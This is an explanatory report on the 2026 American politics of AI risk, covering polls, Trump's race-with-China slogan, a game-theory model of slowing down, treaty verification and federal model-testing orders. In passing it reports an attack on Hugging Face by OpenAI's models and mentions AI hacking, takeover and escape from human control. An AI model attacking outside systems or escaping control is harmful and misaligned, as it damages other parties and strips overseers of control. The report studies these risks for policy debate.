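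Some warnings advertise a company's products better than others. A company that says its model can break into a bank may impress customers with the model's abilities, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence gives them no reason to buy its products. By August, Kahn reports, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it had better ways than warnings to convince investors that its technology was valuable.

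Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, so he is unlikely to have invented the danger to sell shares. His warnings can still help the company's business even if he believes them.

The warnings can also hurt AI companies. Baker complained on the podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centers and making business harder for AI companies. Baker and Sacks could both be right if the warnings help Anthropic and hurt the rest of the industry, but Anthropic also needs data centers, so opposition to them would hurt it too.

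Companies that sell shares to the American public have to describe the main risks to their business. These disclosures are poor evidence of either honesty or hype, because lawyers write them partly to protect the company from lawsuits by investors who lose money. But voluntary warnings can help people sue the company, because negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. For example, Amodei's prediction about a swarm taking over the internet would make it hard for Anthropic to claim that it had never considered the possibility.

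Caution has also brought Anthropic into conflict with the government. In January 2026 the Pentagon wanted the company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance before it would agree to a $200 million contract, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Describing its own models as a national security risk also makes it harder for Anthropic to object when officials act on that description. The Commerce Department did so in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

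### Critics who think Anthropic asks for too little

Some of Anthropic's critics believe the danger is real but think the company's response is too weak. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, pointed out that in January Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years but wanted to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules later. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly light law, and Hashim saw no reason to expect stricter laws to pass faster. He also accused Anthropic of watering down bills in the past and of taking investment from the kind of undemocratic countries Amodei warns about.

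Hashim thought this mismatch made it easy to dismiss Amodei as "just another tech CEO crying wolf". An executive exaggerating the danger to get favorable rules might well combine frightening predictions with modest demands, but so might a sincere one who thought Congress would reject anything stronger. The June proposal partly met Hashim's objection because it included mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

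Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and state laws, and says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Other critics, including the organizers of the "MisAnthropic Statement", have been harsher. These people are hard to fit into Sacks's account of the warnings as a strategy to benefit Anthropic, because they want rules that would cost Anthropic more.

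Sacks and people who favor regulation share a worry that AI companies might choose their own evaluators. He questioned the independence of METR, the research group Amodei named as an example of an outside evaluator. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the design of regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators could follow that advice and still adopt some of what Anthropic proposes, such as mandatory testing, while setting the thresholds themselves and choosing evaluators who don't depend on the companies for money or access.

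## Is public concern about AI the product of a campaign?

Judging by the polls, public concern about AI is mostly not the product of a campaign. Americans were already wary of AI in the spring of 2026, months before Coxon resigned, and far more of them expected AI to take jobs than to end humanity. But warnings from advocates and the press probably increased the fear of extinction, especially among liberals, and they helped make AI a much bigger topic in September.

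If a campaign created public concern about AI, that concern should have grown as the campaign grew and followed its themes. This gives a rough test of Sacks's claim.

### Before and after September

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans in almost the same words whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52% by August 2023. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that it has barely changed since. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

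The 2023 jump in concern is the best evidence for Sacks in these figures. That spring, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. But millions of people also used a chatbot for the first time in those months, and Pew's numbers don't show how much each contributed. The years since are more informative. According to estimates from Weiss-Blatt and Coefficient Giving, donors gave far more to AI safety in 2024 than in an average year of the previous decade, yet the share of worried Americans stayed flat.

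In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, the year Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the public's distrust. The share rose to 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)). In a second poll, released on 30 September, 53% did (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Coxon's thread came between the two polls. The two-point drop is too small to mean anything, but a campaign that had manufactured the public's concern in September should have produced a large rise.

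| Pollster | Answer | 2023 | 2025 | Spring or early summer 2026 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 52% | 50% | 52% | – |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | – | – | 55% | 53% |

These questions are about AI in general, and fear of extinction has followed a different course. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov (2023) that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By November the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% on a similar question, from a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. This fear seems to have faded after the warnings of 2023, while the wider unease that Pew measures did not. If the warnings had been sustaining that unease, it should have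 declined too.

The fear of extinction has since come back, at least on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In late September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of all adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But the question was only about a possibility, and someone who thinks the chance is 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned.

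YouGov's figures need more caution than Pew's because people volunteer to join YouGov's panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares only American polls that recruit people at random. To show how volunteer polls can mislead, it cites one in which 20% of young adults agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, against 3% when Pew asked a random sample. All five surveys it includes found more Americans negative about AI than positive.

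Sacks could object that the donors started work in 2014, seven years before Pew's first question, so the polls began too late to detect the campaign's effect. The polls can't rule this out, but the donors spent most of their money in those years on research and on persuading specialists, which is unlikely to have worried a third of the country.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which the two companies disclosed on 21 July 2026, was a cause of alarm that advocates had no part in creating. The disclosure came too late to affect the spring and early summer polls. It may well have contributed to the fear of extinction in September, but none of these series has a reading between 21 July and 8 September, so nobody can use them to separate its effect from that of Coxon's thread.

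### Jobs, electricity bills and extinction

The best-funded advocates warn mainly about losing control of AI, but ordinary Americans worry more about work. In June 2026, 71% told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years. By contrast, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27% thought extinction from AI was likely and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

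Messaging has played some part in the worry about jobs too. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and news outlets repeated the warning widely. But when Gallup asked in 2023, three quarters of Americans already expected AI to reduce jobs. Some workers outside offices are worried too. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

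Opinions have changed most among young adults. The share of Americans under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%, which partly explains why the national figure looks so steady. The share under 30 had already risen eight points by June 2025, when safety groups had barely started paying makers of online videos. A supporter of Sacks might still point to those payments, since young people watch a lot of online video, but young adults' own job prospects fit the timing better. In one year, the share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI would reduce jobs rose by 13 points, to 75%.

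In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building an AI data center in their community. Opponents most often cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition in a survey of 1,330 citizens that began in February, in which 49% opposed a local data center and 21% favored one. The difference is probably due to the survey's neutral option, which 30% chose.

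By 2025, residents had started to win some of these fights. In August, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data center project. In September, Google withdrew its plan for a data center on the edge of Indianapolis after neighbors organized against it. The neighbors did run a campaign, but it was an ordinary one about land, water and power, with meetings and yard signs, and they ran it under their own names.

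Many Americans also worry about how technology affects children. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development, 84% about misinformation and 83% about privacy. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The survey covered technology in general, so some respondents were probably thinking of phones and social media.

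Even on safety, Americans are less focused on rogue machines than the advocates are. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers tied as the top priorities for government, with about eight in ten adults calling each extremely or very important. Keeping AI under human control closely matches the advocates' message, so public concern does overlap with theirs, but that poll dates from after Coxon's thread and has no earlier figure to compare it with.

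### Other countries

Comparing countries could help separate advocacy from other causes of public concern, because the organizations and donors Sacks blames are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain. The United States does stand out in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Jungco (2025), in *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*, describes the country as the most anxious of all.

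But Italy had the same share as the United States, 50%, and it has nothing like America's network of AI-safety charities. Australia, Brazil and Greece were only slightly behind. In South Korea, a rich and technologically advanced country, the share was 16%. No plausible measure of advocacy would put Italy and the United States at one end and South Korea at the other.

Pew's larger survey of 37 countries, published in September 2026, found that concern was most widespread in high-income countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people in many countries expect AI to cause job losses. Rich countries have more advocates, but they also have more office workers whose jobs AI might do, so the difference between countries doesn't show whether a campaign produced the concern.

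Alarm about AI spread quickly to Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its polling to the week's series of warnings. Britons read the same thread and headlines as Americans, so their rising worry is evidence that September's news had an effect, whoever was behind the news.

### What specialists think

Sacks's case is much weaker because experts share the public's fear of AI. The longest record of their views comes from surveys of researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, which AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median answer for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% each time, even though AI improved enormously and advocates raised and spent hundreds of millions of dollars between 2016 and 2023. The 2022 survey closed before ChatGPT came out.

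The surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 21% of the researchers contacted replied in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply in 2022 would have answered 1%, the median for the whole group would have been 1%, not 5%. AI Impacts has also taken grants from Open Philanthropy, though the funder can't have dictated the answers of hundreds of researchers.

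The wording of the question also affected the answers. The 2022 median doubled when the question named loss of control as the cause, although extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, so the researchers surveyed were evidently giving impressions rather than calculations. Still, the results count against the idea that only activists and donors take extinction seriously.

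Nonetheless, 56% of AI experts in a 2024 Pew survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, according to The Next Web (2026). An expert can expect this and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. But the survey supports a milder version of Sacks's claim, that ordinary Americans are more pessimistic about AI than the people who know it best.

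The lab employees' July statement on pacing is harder to interpret than a survey. More than 1,200 employees signed it, but because they volunteered, that number is a minimum for how many were concerned, and we can infer little from it about what share were. The statement asked only for the means to slow down, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. It came a week after the Hugging Face disclosure and six weeks before Coxon's thread, so he can't have caused the signers' concern.

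### Is the concern partisan?

Sacks told CBS that politicians had reason to amplify fear before the midterms. If he meant Democrats, the polls partly support him, but Democrats only recently became the more worried party. Republicans were more worried from 2021 until 2024. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell nine points from 2023 to 2025, which brought the parties level. By June 2026 Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 56% to 49%.

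Democrats became more worried about AI while Republicans became less worried, and both changes need explaining. Voters often take cues from their own party's leaders. In January 2025 Donald Trump, who championed AI, returned to the presidency with Sacks as his adviser, and that may have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats. If so, the White House's own messages caused some of the partisan gap that Sacks complains about.

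The partisan gap was wider after Coxon's thread, at least on questions about danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But many Republicans also thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, found that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

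Neither party had gained much from the issue by then. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. The Democrats' two-point lead, six weeks before an election, was smaller than the organizers of a partisan campaign would have hoped for.

Some of the fiercest opposition to Sacks has come from his own side. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. When the administration tried again that November to override state laws, the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas, Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, publicly objected. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacked Sacks by name. Their complaints differed from Coxon's and were mostly about children, jobs, states' rights and the power of big technology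 companies. Bannon in particular is very unlikely to take instructions from effective altruists.

### How far can messages move opinion?

Sacks is right that coverage and advocacy can change what people think. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. All the groups remained much more worried about those immediate harms.

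An experiment like this measures people's answers minutes after they read a headline, and the effect may fade within days. It also leaves out the repetition that a real campaign relies on. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White came closer to real conditions in a 2017 study in *Science*, although it wasn't about AI. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects, such as immigration or climate, in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote extra posts on the subject equal to about 63% of a normal day's total. The balance of opinion in the posts moved by only about two percentage points.

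September 2026 looks similar on a much larger scale. Polling by Blue Rose Research showed AI taking up far more of the public's attention within a week, while the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more harm than good was about the same as in March. Most people who noticed the story had already made up their minds about AI in general. Those whose views shifted seem to have become more worried about extinction in particular, or more likely to call the risks very serious.

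The extra attention can matter even if opinions hardly change. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but didn't list it among their top two issues. Advocates only had to get those voters to care about AI when they voted, without convincing them of anything new. To that extent, Sacks's word "amplify" describes what happened in September better than "op" does.

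## What did Trump mean by "whoever wins AI, wins"?

Trump meant that the country with the best AI will have more economic and military power than any rival, and that the United States would risk giving that position to China by slowing down. He has a point about China, because the American lead is probably only months long and could disappear if the United States alone slowed down. His argument is weaker where it assumes that a lead will last and that the winner will be able to control the AI it has built.

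### Doonbeg and the next day

On Sunday 13 September, Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

Trump allowed for safety measures but gave no details. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, in remarks that Superville and Tang reported. He complained that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

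On Monday he was much less accommodating. He wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes the post's slogan, now in capitals: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Trump also used the word "hoax" that day, and reporters differ on what he meant by it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes a post in which he applied it to "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad". Rozen reported that he was describing the executives' calls for federal regulation. The difference matters because someone can think extinction is a fantasy and still want rules against AI-assisted hacking.

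Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He seems to have meant that the executives were being foolish. But Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting regulation because the company would profit from it, and he and Trump can't both be right about the same rules. If Trump is right that strong regulation would ruin these companies, the fact that they are asking for it is evidence that their fear is sincere.

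Trump also claimed that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centers, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". On the same day, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticized the calls for a slowdown, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. China might still be privately pleased. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but, as Stan points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026), he didn't say where Xi had announced this.

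### An older slogan

Trump was making this argument before Coxon resigned. On 23 July, at an event about data centers' electricity costs, he said that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period", according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026). He also said "whoever wins the AI race is going to win AI" in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Trump*, probably the one with Trace Gallagher that appears in Fox News' *Trump warns AI race is 'biggest thing' in hundreds of years*. In the same excerpt, he mentioned a suspicion that China was paying for opposition to data centers. It isn't clear whether he used the exact slogan in early September, in the week before the resignation.

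"Full speed ahead" sums up Trump's position fairly well, but the phrase doesn't appear to be his. The closest match is Vice President JD Vance's "full pedal to the metal", from a radio interview reported in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. Trump was nearly as emphatic, promising to "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026). He also wrote that he would "not stand by and let this happen", which Ayobami's *I won't tolerate attempts to slow AI growth* (2026) presents as a response to attempts to slow AI down. On 22 September he rejected "globalist" control of the technology (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A week later, though, he announced an accord with AI companies that included outside reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have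 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

### The argument behind it

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will give the country that leads it decisive economic and military power.
2. The leader will keep its lead.
3. If the United States slows down, China will take the lead.
4. So the United States must not slow down.

Trump and his allies have mostly argued for the first step. At a White House roundtable, Trump presented AI as the key to future military and economic supremacy (National Herald, *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that if China won it would "seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero',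 China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

The military half of this claim is plausible, because a country whose models find security holes in computer networks first can patch its own networks and attack other countries'.

The economic half is more doubtful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading a new technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but it was the United States that overtook Britain, and Ding credits America's large supply of ordinary engineers who could use new machines in many industries. If AI works the same way, winning will depend on how well hospitals, factories and offices use it, and a delay of a few weeks at one lab will hardly matter.

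Trump hasn't said what would count as winning. It could mean having the best model in a given month, the most computing power, the most customers abroad, or a military advantage so large that China couldn't resist it. The United States could have the best model and lose that lead by the next release. Only something like the military advantage would justify the slogan's claim that whoever wins AI wins overall.

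### Does a lead last?

Leads in important technologies often don't last. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but that didn't give it permanent control of world affairs.

AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and reaches a model that doubles the pace of research. When China reaches the same point six months later, the Americans have done another year's worth of work at the old pace, so the gap in ability has doubled. But China's research now runs at double speed too, so it can do that work in six months and is still six months behind. The leader has a bigger advantage for the same length of time. It wins for good only if it uses those months to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's data centers, or if it keeps the rival from ever reaching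 the faster pace.

The radio host Hugh Hewitt asked Sacks, more or less, whether the first country to make the breakthroughs gains an advantage that grows exponentially, so that nobody else can catch up. "Well, that's possible," Sacks replied, then said that America just didn't want to fall behind. His answer is sensible but much weaker than "whoever wins AI, wins".

There is a tension in Trump's position. A lead in AI is most likely to be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly, which is also when Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei most fear losing control of it. If their fears are a hoax because AI will develop like an ordinary technology, leads in it will probably shrink over time, as they usually do. Trump could still be consistent if he believes that AI will become powerful enough to settle who runs the world and will also be easy to control. He would need to argue that it will be easy to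 control, which so far he has only asserted.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump said in an August interview that the US was ahead "by a lot," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. Sacks had described a much smaller lead in June. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he told Kudlow, according to Fox Business. "So really, every month counts."

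Sacks is closer to the independent estimates. PolitiFact, checking Trump's claims in January 2026, found that industry leaders and experts put Chinese models just a few months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated that month that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In July, PBS News Hour's *China's latest AI model threatens U.S. lead in tech race* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were narrowing the gap despite having far less computing power. These estimates all date from before September, and one strong release on either side can change the gap. They also compare released models, which may not be the best ones the companies have built.

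AI methods spread quickly between companies. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and published its weights and a description of how it worked. OpenAI then said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

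This weakens the third step of Trump's argument a little. If Chinese labs keep up partly by copying American work, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. They wouldn't stop, because they also do original research, but a month's delay in California might shorten the American lead by less than a month.

Chips are a more durable advantage. PolitiFact found that the United States has a commanding lead in the quality and quantity of AI chips, while China is stronger in electricity generation and, according to experts, talent. A country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. China could match the best American model and still run far fewer copies of its own, which would matter a great deal if millions of AI agents do the work.

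The government has protected this advantage less than the slogan suggests. It loosened export limits under Sacks, and in December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but someone who believes every month counts should worry about selling a rival the equipment it most lacks.

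### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, can show when racing makes sense. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or slow down. A country gets 100 points for leading alone, 60 for being level and 20 for being behind, and a catastrophe leaves both with zero.

The table shows each country's average score at three levels of danger, with the American score first. With "some danger", the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do. With "great danger", the chances are 50% and 75%. If both slow down, they are safe. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

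| Choices | No danger | Some danger | Great danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| US races, China slows down | 100, 20 | 90, 18 | 50, 10 |
| US slows down, China races | 20, 100 | 18, 90 | 10, 50 |
| Both race | 60, 60 | 48, 48 | 15, 15 |

If there is no danger, Trump is right. Racing gives the United States 100 points instead of 60 if China slows down, and 60 instead of 20 if China races. Neither country does better when both slow down than when both race.

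When there is some danger, each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, they get 48 points each instead of the 60 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down isn't enough to escape it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

If the danger is great, a country's best reply to a slowdown by the other is to slow down too, because racing ahead alone would bring it 50 points instead of 60. Each country then needs to trust the other to slow down, as do rival labs that would both prefer a joint slowdown. With these numbers, each country should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

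Scoring a catastrophe at zero favors racing, because it makes extinction only slightly worse than second place. If a catastrophe scored minus 300, a country would do better to slow down when its rival did whenever the risk from racing alone was above 10%, which is close to Hubinger's estimate for the next decade. So two people can agree about China and the odds of disaster but still disagree about racing, because one thinks losing to China would be nearly as bad as dying.

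The game leaves out the fact that America is ahead. A leader can give up part of its lead and still be in front. In a 2013 model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that a disaster becomes more likely when the teams are hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, that it can also become more likely when they know each other's abilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas one with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. If Trump is right that America leads "by a lot", it can be more cautious than he wants and still stay ahead.

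### What is winning worth without control?

Altman accepted that pacing would have drawbacks but thought it would be "well worth" them. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" or let AI's abilities outrun the methods for aligning and monitoring it. It hardly matters which country builds the winning system if nobody can control it.

Trump's suggestion that winning would help with the risks partly answers this. A country in the lead has some time to test and fix its models before a less careful rival catches up. But this makes AI safer only if the country gives up some of its lead to do that work, and a government that treats every delay as a defeat will never do so.

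Trump's claim that a strong president is enough of a guardrail also has some substance. He wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government did temporarily block one of the company's advanced models. So in practice he accepts that some delays are justified. But a president can only stop a danger he knows about, so he needs someone to test the models and tell him about the dangers.

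House Speaker Mike Johnson took a middle position on the Sunday of the Doonbeg remarks. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but said the country must not lose its edge over China. Whether it can have both depends on how much the rules would slow AI development. Requiring a company to publish its safety procedures takes almost no time away from research. Sacks was objecting to much heavier regulation, "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs.

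If each day of delay shortened the lead Sacks described by a full day, Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay would use up 15% to 23% of it. The "speed limit" in Amodei's plan, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would use up more because it would apply to every generation of models. At worst, it could use up the whole lead in two to four generations, but the actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working without the new model during each wait. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for safety research is longer than the lead, so the United States couldn't take that much time alone and expect to stay in front.

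### Would China slow down too?

Coxon wanted the two countries to slow down together. He hoped people in China working on the same technology would come to the same conclusion, and thought it should be "easy to cooperate." Altman also wanted the government's help with international coordination.

"Easy" is too optimistic. Sacks's argument that every month counts assumes that China would keep going, and he has some reason to think so. A country in second place may not want to freeze the race while it is behind, and Chinese officials could suspect that the Americans had invented a safety problem to keep them there. In January Sacks also warned that too much "pessimism" at home could lose America the race (Bove, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, 2026).

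Guo criticized the calls for a slowdown, but China might reject Amodei's plan and still discuss one that bound both sides equally. Amodei had proposed limits among companies in democratic countries, which left China out, and Guo spoke of global governance as something worth protecting. China's leaders would also lose power, and possibly their lives, if an AI system escaped human control.

Even if China were willing to make an agreement, it would need to prove that it was complying. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years, in part because the treaty had no inspections. But when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, inspectors visited the sites and counted the missiles.

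AI models are harder to count than missiles, since a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. But training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and only a few companies make the chips. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the training runs the owner had declared.

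A scheme like this would work only if inspectors knew where most of the chips were, and smuggled chips wouldn't be on anyone's list. Better methods also reduce the computing power that a given model needs, so cheating would get easier every year. And a lab could make progress by setting thousands of AI agents to work on research, which might look like ordinary business use from outside.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the "some danger" game, a country that cheats successfully gets 90 points instead of 60. If the other side catches it in time and goes back to racing, the cheater gets only 48. Cheating therefore lowers a country's expected score once the chance of getting caught is above about 71%. The agreement could still hold if inspectors missed one secret project in five, but not if they missed half.

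Nobody knows which of these would be closer to the truth for AI, because the two countries have never tried it. They agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither can easily check whether the other is complying. Trump said in July that he and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing and would do so again when Xi came to Washington on 24 September.

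## Did the government go full speed ahead?

The government mostly did go full speed ahead on AI development, as the Trump administration set no limit on how fast companies could build AI. But it intervened in the release of some finished models. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days, then persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. When Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September, his officials had spent the summer deciding when some models could reach the public. Sacks had opposed the testing policy behind these decisions, but by then he had mostly lost that fight.

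### From state laws to model testing

Sacks had the most influence while he was still AI czar. Congress had refused to override state AI laws, so Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December 2025. The Revolving Door Project credits the order to Sacks. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the order also directed Sacks and Kratsios to propose a federal law that would override them. The White House released a national AI framework on 20 March 2026. House Republican leaders promised the same day to act on it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026).

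Sacks stepped down six days later. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, and officials began to worry that hackers could use such a model against banks and hospitals. By early May, the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier approach.

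Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but called it off hours before the ceremony. The order would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump since the previous night, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source said that Sacks "hated" the order, which the source dismissed as "just something doomers wanted". The Jakarta Post (2026) relayed reports that Sacks's call blindsided White House staff, who had thought he supported the order.

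Fortune (2026) credits Sacks with derailing the order. But Axios's source said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", so Trump probably already agreed with Sacks.

The victory lasted 12 days. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an index of government records that includes a new draft of an AI security order dated 24 May, three days after the canceled ceremony. On 2 June Trump signed an order that Lennett calls nearly identical to the one he had shelved (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The new order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, which is the most Sacks's side could claim to have won.

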